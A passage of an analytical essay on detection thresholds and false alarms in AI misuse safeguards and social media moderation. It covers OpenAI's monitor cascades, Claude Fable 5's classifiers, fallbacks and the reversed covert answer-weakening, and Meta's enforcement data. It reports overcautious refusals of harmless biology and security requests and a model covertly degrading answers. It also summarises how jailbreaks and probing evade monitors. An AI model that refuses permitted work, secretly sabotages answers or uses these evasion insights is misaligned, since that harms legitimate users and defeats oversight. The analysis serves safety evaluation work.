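| Reasoning model | Hard cases labelled by biology experts | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The hard cases included borderline examples of dual-use research and jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor. OpenAI set the first threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content, and says it accepted lower precision in both stages to catch more of the dangerous exchanges.

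Multiplying the two recalls gives a combined recall of 80.4%, assuming the stages miss cases independently. This assumption matters little because, if both figures held for the same set of harmful queries, combined recall would be between 79.8%, where the stages never miss the same query, and 83.8%, where the reasoning model misses every query the classifier misses.

The difference between the test sets matters much more. The 96% was measured on biology content in general, nearly all of it harmless. A plain request for help with a pathogen is probably easier to recognise as biology than the average message, but one in code words could be much harder. The 83.8%, like the results of OpenAI's mental health tests, comes from deliberately hard cases, so the product of the two figures is only a rough guide to recall in real traffic.

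The first stage is easier to test because it detects a subject. A sample of ordinary traffic contains many messages about biology but might contain no attempt to build a weapon. The classifier's measured precision also applies to real traffic if biology makes up a similar share of the test set. Based on its precision and recall, the number of messages the classifier escalates would be about 1.3 times the number that concern biology.

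The card does not give that share, the escalation rate or the false positive rate on ordinary traffic. The false positive rate can't be calculated from the reasoning model's precision alone, because precision also depends on how many of the hard cases were harmful. The model wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless cases if half of the hard cases were harmful, and about 5% if a tenth were. Either rate would probably be lower on everyday biology questions.

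Suppose that 3% of a million queries concern biology and 100 of those are harmful. The classifier would escalate about 39,000 queries. If the reasoning model wrongly flagged 1% of them, the system would block about 390 benign queries along with about 80 harmful ones. At 5%, it would block about 1,950 benign queries, and only 4% of its blocks would be correct. An outsider cannot tell which error rate is closer to the real one.

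OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three weeks later, repeats these figures because the company used the same monitors and did not retest them. It also reports 28,367 new jailbreak attempts by participants on a public red-teaming platform, of which 277 succeeded. OpenAI sorted the successful ones into six types, and staff reviewed ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two turned out not to be harmful.

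If those 58 examples were independent, the result would imply a miss rate of at most about 5%. But examples of the same type share a method, so they may amount to as few as six independent successes, which would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 39%. The result is therefore compatible with the lower recall on hard cases.

OpenAI worries less about any single miss than about a method that repeatedly evades detection. It expects someone building a biological weapon to need help over weeks or months, which gives the detectors many chances to flag the account. During red-teaming of GPT-5, the system blocked participants once every four messages on average. In a two-day test of account enforcement on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI found that every active red-teamer reached the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned them all. Red-teamers send far more suspicious messages than a cautious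 attacker would. The test also included no ordinary biologists, so it does not measure how many of them would have reached the queue.

### Why the reasoning model sees only filtered traffic

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) explains the economics of this arrangement. The two models are publicly available and related to Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI uses internally. Each takes a written policy and a piece of content, and reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. An operator can change the rules by editing the policy, whereas a conventional classifier needs new labelled examples and more training.

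This flexibility requires more computing and can reduce accuracy. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. A dedicated classifier is therefore the better choice when the policy is stable and examples are plentiful, while a reasoning model is more useful for a new harm with few examples or a rule that changes often.

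In OpenAI's hardest test, a model had to apply several policies to each text and scored a point only if it got all of them right. Safety Reasoner did so for 52.2% of texts, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard for 46.3%, and the much bigger general model GPT-5-thinking for 43.2%. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%. On two simpler moderation tests, the related public models scored within two percentage points of Safety Reasoner.

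OpenAI says that reasoning models are too slow and use too much compute to run on all of a platform's content. It therefore uses smaller classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner examines. If a topical check uses 1 unit of compute and a reasoning check uses 100, the cascade in the example above uses about 4.9 units per query, compared with 100 for running the reasoning check on everything. Nearly all of the 3.9 units used for reasoning go to harmless biology. A filter for dangerous biology could therefore reduce compute further, but it would have to make the difficult judgements that OpenAI leaves to the larger model.

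In some cases OpenAI instead runs Safety Reasoner alongside the conversation and intervenes afterwards if it finds something unsafe. The user does not have to wait, but may already have read the harmful answer. Under the earlier threshold rule, a late intervention needs stronger evidence to justify the same disruption because it averts a smaller fraction of the harm. The delay loses little protection against an attacker who needs months of help, but a lot if one answer is enough.

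### Changes in 2026

By July 2026, the two-stage design also covered cybersecurity. OpenAI added classifiers with GPT-5.6 that month that read the activations of the family's two larger models, Sol and Terra. These work alongside the older topical classifiers, and a flag from either type sends the content to a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. For higher-risk uses, an activation classifier can also pause an answer while a second check runs. If that check finds nothing harmful, the answer resumes, so a false alarm cleared this way only delays the answer.

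OpenAI now reports recall for the whole cascade, on difficult cases that experts and its own staff had checked:

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Recall on answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall recall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

If a case counts as caught when the system flags either the prompt or the answer, and all three rows cover the same cases, independent misses would give an overall recall of 98.7% in biology and 94.9% in cybersecurity. The reported figures are lower, which implies that the system's misses on prompts and answers are correlated, at about 0.4 in biology and 0.8 in cybersecurity. Checking prompts as well as answers adds five percentage points of recall in biology but less than one in cybersecurity, though flagging a prompt may still be useful because it lets the system act sooner.

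Unlike the 2025 table, the new one has no precision column, so it does not show whether the detectors improved or OpenAI lowered a threshold. The test cases also changed. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had unusually detailed access to the safeguards, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks it received, but the institute expected to find more.

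By September, with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was also varying the intervention by account. For accounts it considers higher-risk, the model refuses most dual-use cybersecurity requests, including many that other users are allowed to make. This follows from the threshold rule. If an account's history multiplies the odds of harm by ten, the next query needs only a tenth of the likelihood ratio to justify intervening. The weakness is that false alarms make further false alarms more likely. A security specialist whose ordinary work triggers several mistaken flags may face a stricter threshold, and then more refusals.

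GPT-6 Astra's training also shifted the balance of errors in biology. Without monitors, its rate of unsafe answers to the most serious requests was 0.2%, down from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its rate of unnecessary refusals of benign requests was 2.2%, up from 1.1%. Most operators would probably accept that trade for misuse this severe, although the rise in refusals affects many more people because benign requests far outnumber serious ones.

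The next release showed why the monitors have to work even when the model's training fails. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as rating both new models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on OpenAI's risk scale, and "High" for biology. OpenAI also adjusted the boundary for refusing high-risk requests after finding that the models were less resistant to jailbreaks than before.

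SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a related failure. With the biological classifiers turned off, an early version of Astra rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. Every version with the full production safeguards had refused the task throughout. This is good evidence that the outer safeguards could compensate for a lapse in the model's own refusals, at least on this task. Testing only the complete system would not have revealed the lapse.

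### Sending the request to another model

OpenAI has used rerouting as a milder response to doubtful flags than blocking. When it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it sent requests that its systems suspected of cyber misuse to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI soon admitted that it had flagged too many legitimate users. Its remedy was to let people with a genuine need verify their identity and apply for trusted access, a programme it has since expanded.

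Verifying a user's identity gives the operator information that the request doesn't contain, but it also leaves wrongly flagged users with some of the work of correcting the detector's errors. They have to notice that the answers are weaker, find out why, and hand over personal information. A programmer with no connection to the security industry may never think to apply for verification, and an operator who counts only applications will then underestimate the number of false alarms.

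OpenAI reroutes distressed users in the opposite direction, to a more capable model. In September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which it considered more reliable at following safety guidelines. A false alarm slows the reply and changes its tone. Some users objected strongly to the change in tone because they had chosen a particular model and a different one answered.

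A mistaken reroute has little downside, so rerouting on weak evidence is justified. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 per million, show signs of suicidal thoughts or planning. At that rate, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would reroute about 10,500 messages per million, and 4.5% of those would show these signs. The benefit of rerouting depends on how much better the second model responds.

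### Treating doubtful users as minors

In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18, using signals such as the user's stated age, the account's age and the times of day it is active. When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the protections for minors, which limit content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. An adult misclassified as a minor can appeal by verifying their age, for example with a selfie.

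Minors are far more common than bioterrorists, so an equally accurate detector produces a smaller share of false alarms when it looks for minors. Suppose that 10% of a million accounts belong to minors, and the detector has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. It would correctly restrict 90,000 minors, miss 10,000 and wrongly restrict 45,000 adults. Two thirds of the restrictions would be correct, whereas a detector with the same error rates would produce almost nothing but false alarms if the harm were rare.

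The appeal makes a low threshold easier to defend, because an adult restricted by mistake can lift the restriction with a single check. But the 10,000 minors with adult access have no reason to appeal, so if OpenAI adjusted the threshold based on appeals alone, it would see only evidence for loosening the threshold. To measure misses, it would need a sample of accounts whose owners' ages it knew from another source. Appealing also burdens some adults more than others, since a person who uses ChatGPT for private matters may prefer the restrictions to submitting a photograph.

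### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after automated tools and human investigators flagged it for misuse connected with violence. The company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided against it. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and some had wanted to alert the police.

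The detector and the escalation to a person had therefore both worked. The account had crossed the threshold for a ban but not for a police report, which OpenAI said required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Its investigators had found no evidence of planning for such harm. OpenAI defended a high threshold by arguing that reporting people too readily would invade their privacy, and that officers arriving unannounced could distress young people and their families.

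Critics thought the company had given too much weight to those harms. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said it appeared that OpenAI had had a chance to prevent the killings, and the federal government summoned the company's representatives to explain. Later that month, OpenAI told the government it had loosened its criteria for reporting users, who no longer had to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules, and promised a direct line of contact with the Canadian police.

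The threshold rule shows why reasonable people could disagree. If preventing an attack is worth 10,000 times the harm of a mistaken report, and a report would prevent one attack in ten, then reporting is worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 0.1%. That is far below what "credible and imminent" suggests. But at that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 borderline reports would concern someone who was not going to attack anyone. Those reports would also take up police time, which could lower the share of attacks that a report prevents.

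It is uncertain how much this particular report would have achieved. The police already knew the attacker from earlier calls about mental health, and the killings came eight months after the ban. A report might have changed how officers saw that history, or they might have filed it without acting on it. The ban itself achieved little because the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the attacker's name.

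The case is also a poor basis for estimating error rates. It became public because an attack followed, and the number of accounts that reviewers judged similar but that led to nothing is unknown. Choosing a threshold for police reports requires knowing how many such accounts are followed by an attack and how many are not. OpenAI could supply part of the evidence by publishing how many accounts it bans for violence, how many it reports to the police and what the police conclude about them.

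## Claude Fable 5 and the fallback to a weaker model

Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and changed its safeguards five times over the next five months. The underlying model stayed the same through the first three changes, so they are a natural experiment in moving a threshold.

Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates above all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, mostly defenders of important software, but released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers meant to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). If a classifier fired, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered and the user saw a notice. For cybersecurity, the detector was a probe backed by a stronger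 classifier, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*.

Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions, yet the same safeguards blocked almost all biology requests. Both can be true because few sessions concern biology. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives results from two independent testing firms. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions, while Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Even a fallback rate just under 5% would interrupt almost 50,000 sessions in a million, and at any plausible base rate of harmful use, nearly all of the interrupted sessions would be harmless.

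### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) divides cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. Looking for vulnerabilities in a program is ambiguous, because a defender and an attacker might both do it. Anthropic wanted its classifiers to block all ambiguous and harmful requests, and also had them block a band of probably benign requests next to the ambiguous ones. It calls this band the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

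A safety margin is a deliberately low threshold. It catches some harmful requests that the detector scores too low, and it makes jailbreaks harder. Suppose a request has a 5% probability of being harmful, and an attacker rewords it so that its score implies only a tenth of the true odds, or a probability of about 0.5%. A 1% threshold would let the reworded request through, but a 0.1% threshold would still block it. Anthropic expects many jailbreaks to be minor, getting answers to requests inside the margin but not to seriously harmful ones.

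### Why a fallback makes a false alarm cheaper

A refused user loses the whole value of the answer, but a user who gets a fallback loses only the difference in value between the two models' answers. If an answer from Fable 5 is worth 10 units and one from Opus 4.8 is worth 8, a mistaken refusal loses the user 10 units and a mistaken fallback loses 2. If both prevented the same harm, the fallback would justify a threshold about a fifth as high. Anthropic made a version of this argument at launch, calling a fallback a far better experience than a refusal. A margin this wide would have been much harder to defend if every flag had led to a refusal.

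A fallback also prevents less harm, because Opus 4.8 may still help an attacker. If it would help the attacker as much as Fable 5 would, the switch isn't justified, however likely harm is.

The fallback also helps less when people chose Fable 5 because Opus was not good enough. Rob Patro, a computational biologist, maintains a widely used program that measures gene activity from sequencing data. In *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026), he describes writing detailed instructions for translating the program into another programming language. Fable 5 immediately flagged the request and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8. Patro had already translated other programs with versions of Opus, so the fallback gave him nothing new. Flags can be more disruptive for agents, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) mentions users whose sessions stopped in the middle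 of a task.

A later pair of models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, gives a rough measure of the loss. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents. The two are the same model, so most of the gap probably comes from the safeguards, though some could be chance. If the safeguards caused the whole gap, the classifiers must have intervened on at least 5% of the tasks, and on more if the weaker model solved any of those tasks.

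### The hidden safeguard

At launch, Anthropic treated requests related to developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train one, differently from other requests. Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, a report on its safety testing, and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in a million.

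Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called the policy appalling, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic reversed the decision the day after the launch and apologised. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did.

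*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives, but that it now considered this the wrong tradeoff.

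The technical part of the explanation is plausible. If a notice appears whenever the safeguard triggers, an attacker learns the result of every attempt and can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. Without one, the attacker has to guess from the quality of the answer. Making a safeguard visible therefore lowers its recall against people who search for gaps, and the operator can recover some of that recall by lowering the threshold and accepting more false positives. Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, but it did not estimate how many.

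Secrecy also made each false alarm more harmful. A researcher who received a weakened answer might have trusted it, or published a misleading test of the model, and could not have appealed or switched to another model. If a hidden false alarm does ten times the damage of a visible one, a hidden rate of 0.03% is as bad as a visible rate of 0.3%. People whose requests were never flagged were harmed too, because they could no longer tell whether a poor answer was the model's best. The policy also removed a check on Anthropic's claim of "very few false positives", since users rarely report errors they cannot see.

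The reversal did not satisfy everyone. Willison wanted Anthropic to stop restricting these requests altogether. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while hindering others. This was still true after Anthropic made the fallback visible.

### The classifier added in July

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The controls barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

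Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Lowering a detector's threshold usually has the same effect, reducing misses of one kind and increasing false alarms, but Anthropic did this by training a new classifier. The 99% figure applies only to a technique Anthropic already knew about.

Blocking this behaviour probably prevented little harm. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Sending such requests to Opus 4.8 therefore prevents almost no harm, so the threshold rule justifies hardly any false alarms. Blocking could still be sensible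 if the same technique might later have led to something worse. Anthropic also developed the classifier with the government while the controls were in force, and restoring the whole model to its users was probably worth many interrupted coding sessions.

Anthropic had an interest in describing the breach as minor. It reports that government testers judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

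### The complaints and Anthropic's defence

Reporters quickly found harmless questions that triggered the biology classifier. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, published by Understanding AI, reports that asking "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a switch to the weaker model. Silicon Canals describes tests by The Verge and Business Insider in which questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms also triggered the switch. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported flags in new programming sessions where the only input was "Hello". Something in the researcher's project files may have caused those flags, since the classifiers check those too.

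Security researchers had similar experiences. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, said Fable 5 refused any request even loosely related to cybersecurity, including one to read a blog post. Matt Suiche said asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

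These anecdotes can't be used to estimate how often false alarms occurred, because people post about absurd refusals and not about ordinary answers. They do show that the detector was crude, since a definition of protein would not help someone develop bioweapons and a good detector could easily classify it as harmless.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the decision to block almost all biology. The company's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help not available elsewhere, and the harm could be catastrophic. Dangerous work can also look like ordinary research. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic knew the block would frustrate legitimate users, but says the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months.

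Compared with delaying the launch, the broad block did little harm to biologists. Opus 4.8 would have answered their questions either way, so they mainly lost the time they spent on requests that Fable 5 then rejected. People working in other fields got the stronger model sooner. The estimate of the delay looks reasonable, since the improved biology classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, although the model was unavailable for almost three weeks of that period.

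The defence is weaker as a justification for every false alarm. The question about protein got a normal answer by the time Understanding AI's article appeared, so Anthropic could apparently fix at least some errors within days. A short delay might have let it fix the most obvious ones before release. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to release the model early, as Goldman notes, because it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before. The argument about delay also cannot justify restrictions that remain once the classifier has improved. In August, Anthropic still considered Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

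### The August rewrite

On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. With advice from internal and external experts, it had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe exemptions for harmless uses in more detail, then used the new rules to generate training data and retrain the classifier. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology would usually reach Fable 5, while virology, toxicology and molecular design would still trigger a fallback. By then the fallback model for biology was the newer Opus 5, so each remaining false alarm did less harm, but a malicious user could also get more help from the fallback.

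Raising the threshold moves the system along the same ROC curve, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. A better detector shifts the whole curve, so false alarms can fall without more misses. Either change could produce an 85% fall in fallbacks.

Suppose the scores of benign and harmful biology requests follow two bell curves whose centres are three standard deviations apart. If the launch threshold flagged 90% of benign requests, only about one harmful request in 100,000 would get through. Raising the threshold until false alarms fell by 85% would leave 13.5% of benign requests flagged, but about 3% of harmful ones would get through. To reduce false alarms by as much without any extra misses, retraining would have to move the centres about 5.4 standard deviations apart. Real scores are unlikely to follow bell curves exactly, but the example shows how much a detector has to improve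 to cut false alarms this much without missing more harmful requests.

Anthropic probably did both. It says the detector improved at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, and the detailed exemptions make that credible. But its diagram also shows the boundary moving closer to the dual-use requests, which narrows the safety margin. The loss of recall may well have been small. A classifier that blocks almost all biology is at the far right of its ROC curve, where the curve is nearly flat, so the operator can at first remove many false alarms while adding few misses. Anthropic checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but did not say how often it failed to.

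### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and said that its cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives. Later in the same announcement, it described the figure as the average fall in interventions per session in Claude Code. Part of this fall came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code to exploit them. Blocking these searches had been correct under the old policy, so allowing them reduced interventions without correcting any errors. If 30 of every 100 interventions had been for finding vulnerabilities, the classifier would have needed to eliminate only 30 of the other 70, or 43%, to reach the reported 60%.

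Anthropic also uses the term "false positive" in two ways. In August it counted very low-risk requests blocked by the safety margin as false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines them as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Read literally, that definition excludes requests blocked by the margin, because Anthropic blocks them on purpose. The distinction matters because Anthropic says it chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1, which has greater cybersecurity skills. According to the card, Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

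Anthropic also changed its description of the biology figure. In August it said that all biology-related fallbacks had fallen by 85%, but in September it applied the figure to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the September description is the accurate one, biology fallbacks as a whole fell by less than 85%, unless fallbacks on professional research fell just as much.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early tests on three products. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two subjects accounted for all the blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity. Together with the earlier cuts, these would leave biology fallbacks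 at about 9% of their launch level and cybersecurity interventions at about 16% of their level under Fable 5's safeguards. Both figures are rough because Anthropic measured the cuts on different products and at different times.

Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1. If so, the fall came from a better detector or a narrower policy, not a higher threshold.

### What the falls leave unknown about misses

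A fall in fallbacks provides almost no information about misses, because so few of the flagged queries are harmful. Anthropic published no rate at which Fable's classifiers miss harmful requests in real traffic, before or after any of the changes. The evidence it did give about misses varies from one change to the next:

| Change | Effect on flags | Evidence about misses | Probable kind of change |
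|---|---|---|---|
| Wide margin at launch | Almost all biology blocked | Two narrow jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts | Lower threshold |
| Hidden safeguard made visible | More false alarms expected | None | Lower threshold, to offset probing |
| Classifier added in July | More flags on routine coding | Over 99% of one technique blocked | More recall at the cost of false alarms |
| August rewrite | Biology fallbacks down about 85% | Still "generally" triggers on harmful content | Better detector and higher threshold |
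| Fable 5.1 | Cybersecurity interventions down about 60% | No critical jailbreak found | Narrower policy and better detector |
| Fable 5.2 | Blocks down about 55% | Anthropic reports equal robustness | Better detector, if that is right |

SC Media reports that the 100,000 attempts in the launch tests came from a public contest with about 1,000 hours of effort, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked only on simpler tasks. In a separate automated test, where an attacking program could back up and try again whenever the safeguards blocked it, 5.4% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. In tests without attempts at evasion, the classifiers blocked every offensive task.

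Skilled people did better than the contest suggests. Within a few hours, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, it extended the jailbreak to malicious actions over several steps, but it did not complete a long attack from start to finish. The institute warned that its short test did not measure the safeguards' relative strength.

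None of this shows how the number of misses changed after August. An operator could find out by running the old and new classifiers on the same attacks and the same sample of real traffic. Stored transcripts help with the real-traffic comparison. At launch, Anthropic began storing business customers' Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and reduce false positives. Some customers objected. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the data on the customer's own servers, where the customer does any human review by default. This protects privacy, but it may make Anthropic more dependent on its customers to notice what the detectors missed.

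### Vetted access and the base rate

Anthropic can also change who sends the requests through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, which let professionals apply for models with looser safeguards in their own field. The first biologists had joined by September, when Mythos 5.1 was still open only to certain organisations in the United States. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both programmes as recently expanded.

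Vetting divides the traffic into groups with different base rates without changing the detector's ROC curve. Suppose users send 10,000 dual-use biology requests, of which 10 are harmful, and B is 1,000 times C. The base rate is 0.1%, so blocking every request is about as good as allowing them all. Suppose also that scientists who can prove their identity send 9,000 of the harmless requests. Once these scientists move to a separate programme, 1% of the remaining requests are harmful, and the operator should block each of those requests unless the evidence makes harm at least ten times less likely. If only one in 100,000 requests from the vetted scientists is harmful, the operator should block a request from them only when the evidence makes harm at least 100 times more likely.

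Both groups get a better threshold than they would if they shared one, but a scientist who doesn't join is worse off than before. Students, independent researchers and people outside the eligible countries would be left in a group with a higher share of malicious requests, for which a strict threshold would be correct on average. Vetting is also an imperfect detector. An impostor who passes, or a thief who takes over a verified account, faces much weaker safeguards, so the operator has to set the looser threshold using the base rate among all accounts that pass the check, not just those of genuine scientists.

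An operator can also restrict the task instead of the user. Business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. Users who can only request a scan have fewer ways to misuse the model than users who can type any request, so the operator can offer its strongest model to many more users without first assessing each one's intent.

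## What content moderation records show

Social media platforms have used imperfect detectors to trigger disruptive interventions for longer than AI companies have, and on far more traffic. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, raised its thresholds for intervening, and it has since published six quarters of results. European law also requires large platforms to publish error rates for their automated systems.

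### Two thresholds for two costs

A large platform usually checks a post in several steps. It first compares images and videos with material that people have confirmed as illegal, using a perceptual hash, a short code that barely changes when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. Matching makes few mistakes but can't find new material, so a classifier scores everything else. The platform automatically removes posts that score above a high threshold and sends those that pass only a lower one to a reviewer. Users can appeal a removal.

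The two thresholds reflect the costs of two different interventions. They follow from the earlier rule for escalating doubtful cases to a reviewer who is always right, with C as the harm of a wrongful removal, B the harm averted by an immediate correct one and R the cost of a review. A post also does harm while it waits, so let d be the fraction of B lost in that time. Automatic removal then beats review when

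p > (C − R) ÷ (C + dB),

and review beats leaving the post alone when

p > R ÷ ((1 − d) × B).

Suppose reviewing a post is a tenth as bad as wrongly removing one, and a tenth of a violating post's harm happens while it waits for review. If leaving up an insult does twice as much harm as a wrongful removal, the platform should review posts with a probability of violation between about 6% and 75%, and automatically remove those above 75%. If leaving up a terrorist video does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongful removal, the review range is about 0.01% to 0.9%. Without harm during the wait, the threshold for automatic removal would be 90% in both cases. The main reason to remove severe content automatically at a lower threshold is therefore the harm it does while waiting for review.

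### Meta raises its thresholds

Before 2025, Meta's filters looked for violations of any rule. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that they would focus on illegal and severe content and remove content only at a much higher confidence level. Meta would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them. He called this a tradeoff and said "we're going to catch less bad stuff". The free-speech group FIRE welcomed the change because automated flagging always produces false positives. The digital rights group EFF (2025) was encouraged that Meta admitted its mistakes, some of which had reportedly censored LGBTQ+ content, and hoped the looser rules would help more than just people discussing US politics.

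According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten removals, excluding large spam attacks, may have been mistakes. By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States by raising thresholds, turning off the least accurate systems and sometimes requiring several layers of review. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%.

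A fall in the number of mistakes could reflect less enforcement, as Social Media Today pointed out, rather than more accurate decisions. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports that Facebook acted on 5.8 million items of hate speech in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 79%. If 15% of removals were mistaken in both periods, mistakes would also have fallen by 79%, from 870,000 to 180,000, without any improvement in the detector. Correct removals would have fallen by about 3.9 million, or nearly six for each mistake avoided. That reduction is worthwhile only if wrongly removing a post does about six times as much harm as leaving a hateful one up.

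The estimate is rough because Meta also narrowed its rules on hateful content, so some of those 3.9 million items may no longer have broken them. At an Australian inquiry into antisemitism in July 2026, the commissioner asked Meta's policy director, Benjamin Good, for a plausible explanation of the drop, and he replied, "I truly don't know." He agreed that Meta may leave some content up because nobody reports it, but said the company was monitoring this closely.

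Meta's global figures are more informative because they give a rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a precision of more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). About one removal in ten was therefore still a mistake, at the low end of the range Meta gave for December 2024. If US removals had stayed constant, a 75% cut in mistakes would have reduced the US error rate from 10–20% to 2.5–5%. Either Meta's accuracy improved much more in the United States than elsewhere, or much of the reduction in mistakes came from removing less content.

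Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. Because most posts break no rule, this figure is close to a false positive rate, and it can be that low even if one removal in ten is wrong. People posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so even 0.01% would mean tens of millions of mistakes.

Meta estimates precision by having people label a sample of removals. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says that two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements, and that the measure covers most but not all enforcement. The labellers apply Meta's own rules, so the estimate does not measure whether a rule is too broad.

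### What happened to harmful content

Meta tracks misses by estimating prevalence, the share of all content views that go to violating content, from a random sample of what the detectors left up. This works when the rate is around one in 1,000, because a sample of 100,000 views should then contain about 100 violations, but it would be nearly useless for a harm that occurs once in a million queries.

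In report after report, Meta has said that prevalence stayed consistent in most areas, with a few exceptions. Violent and graphic content on Facebook has been an exception every time:

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
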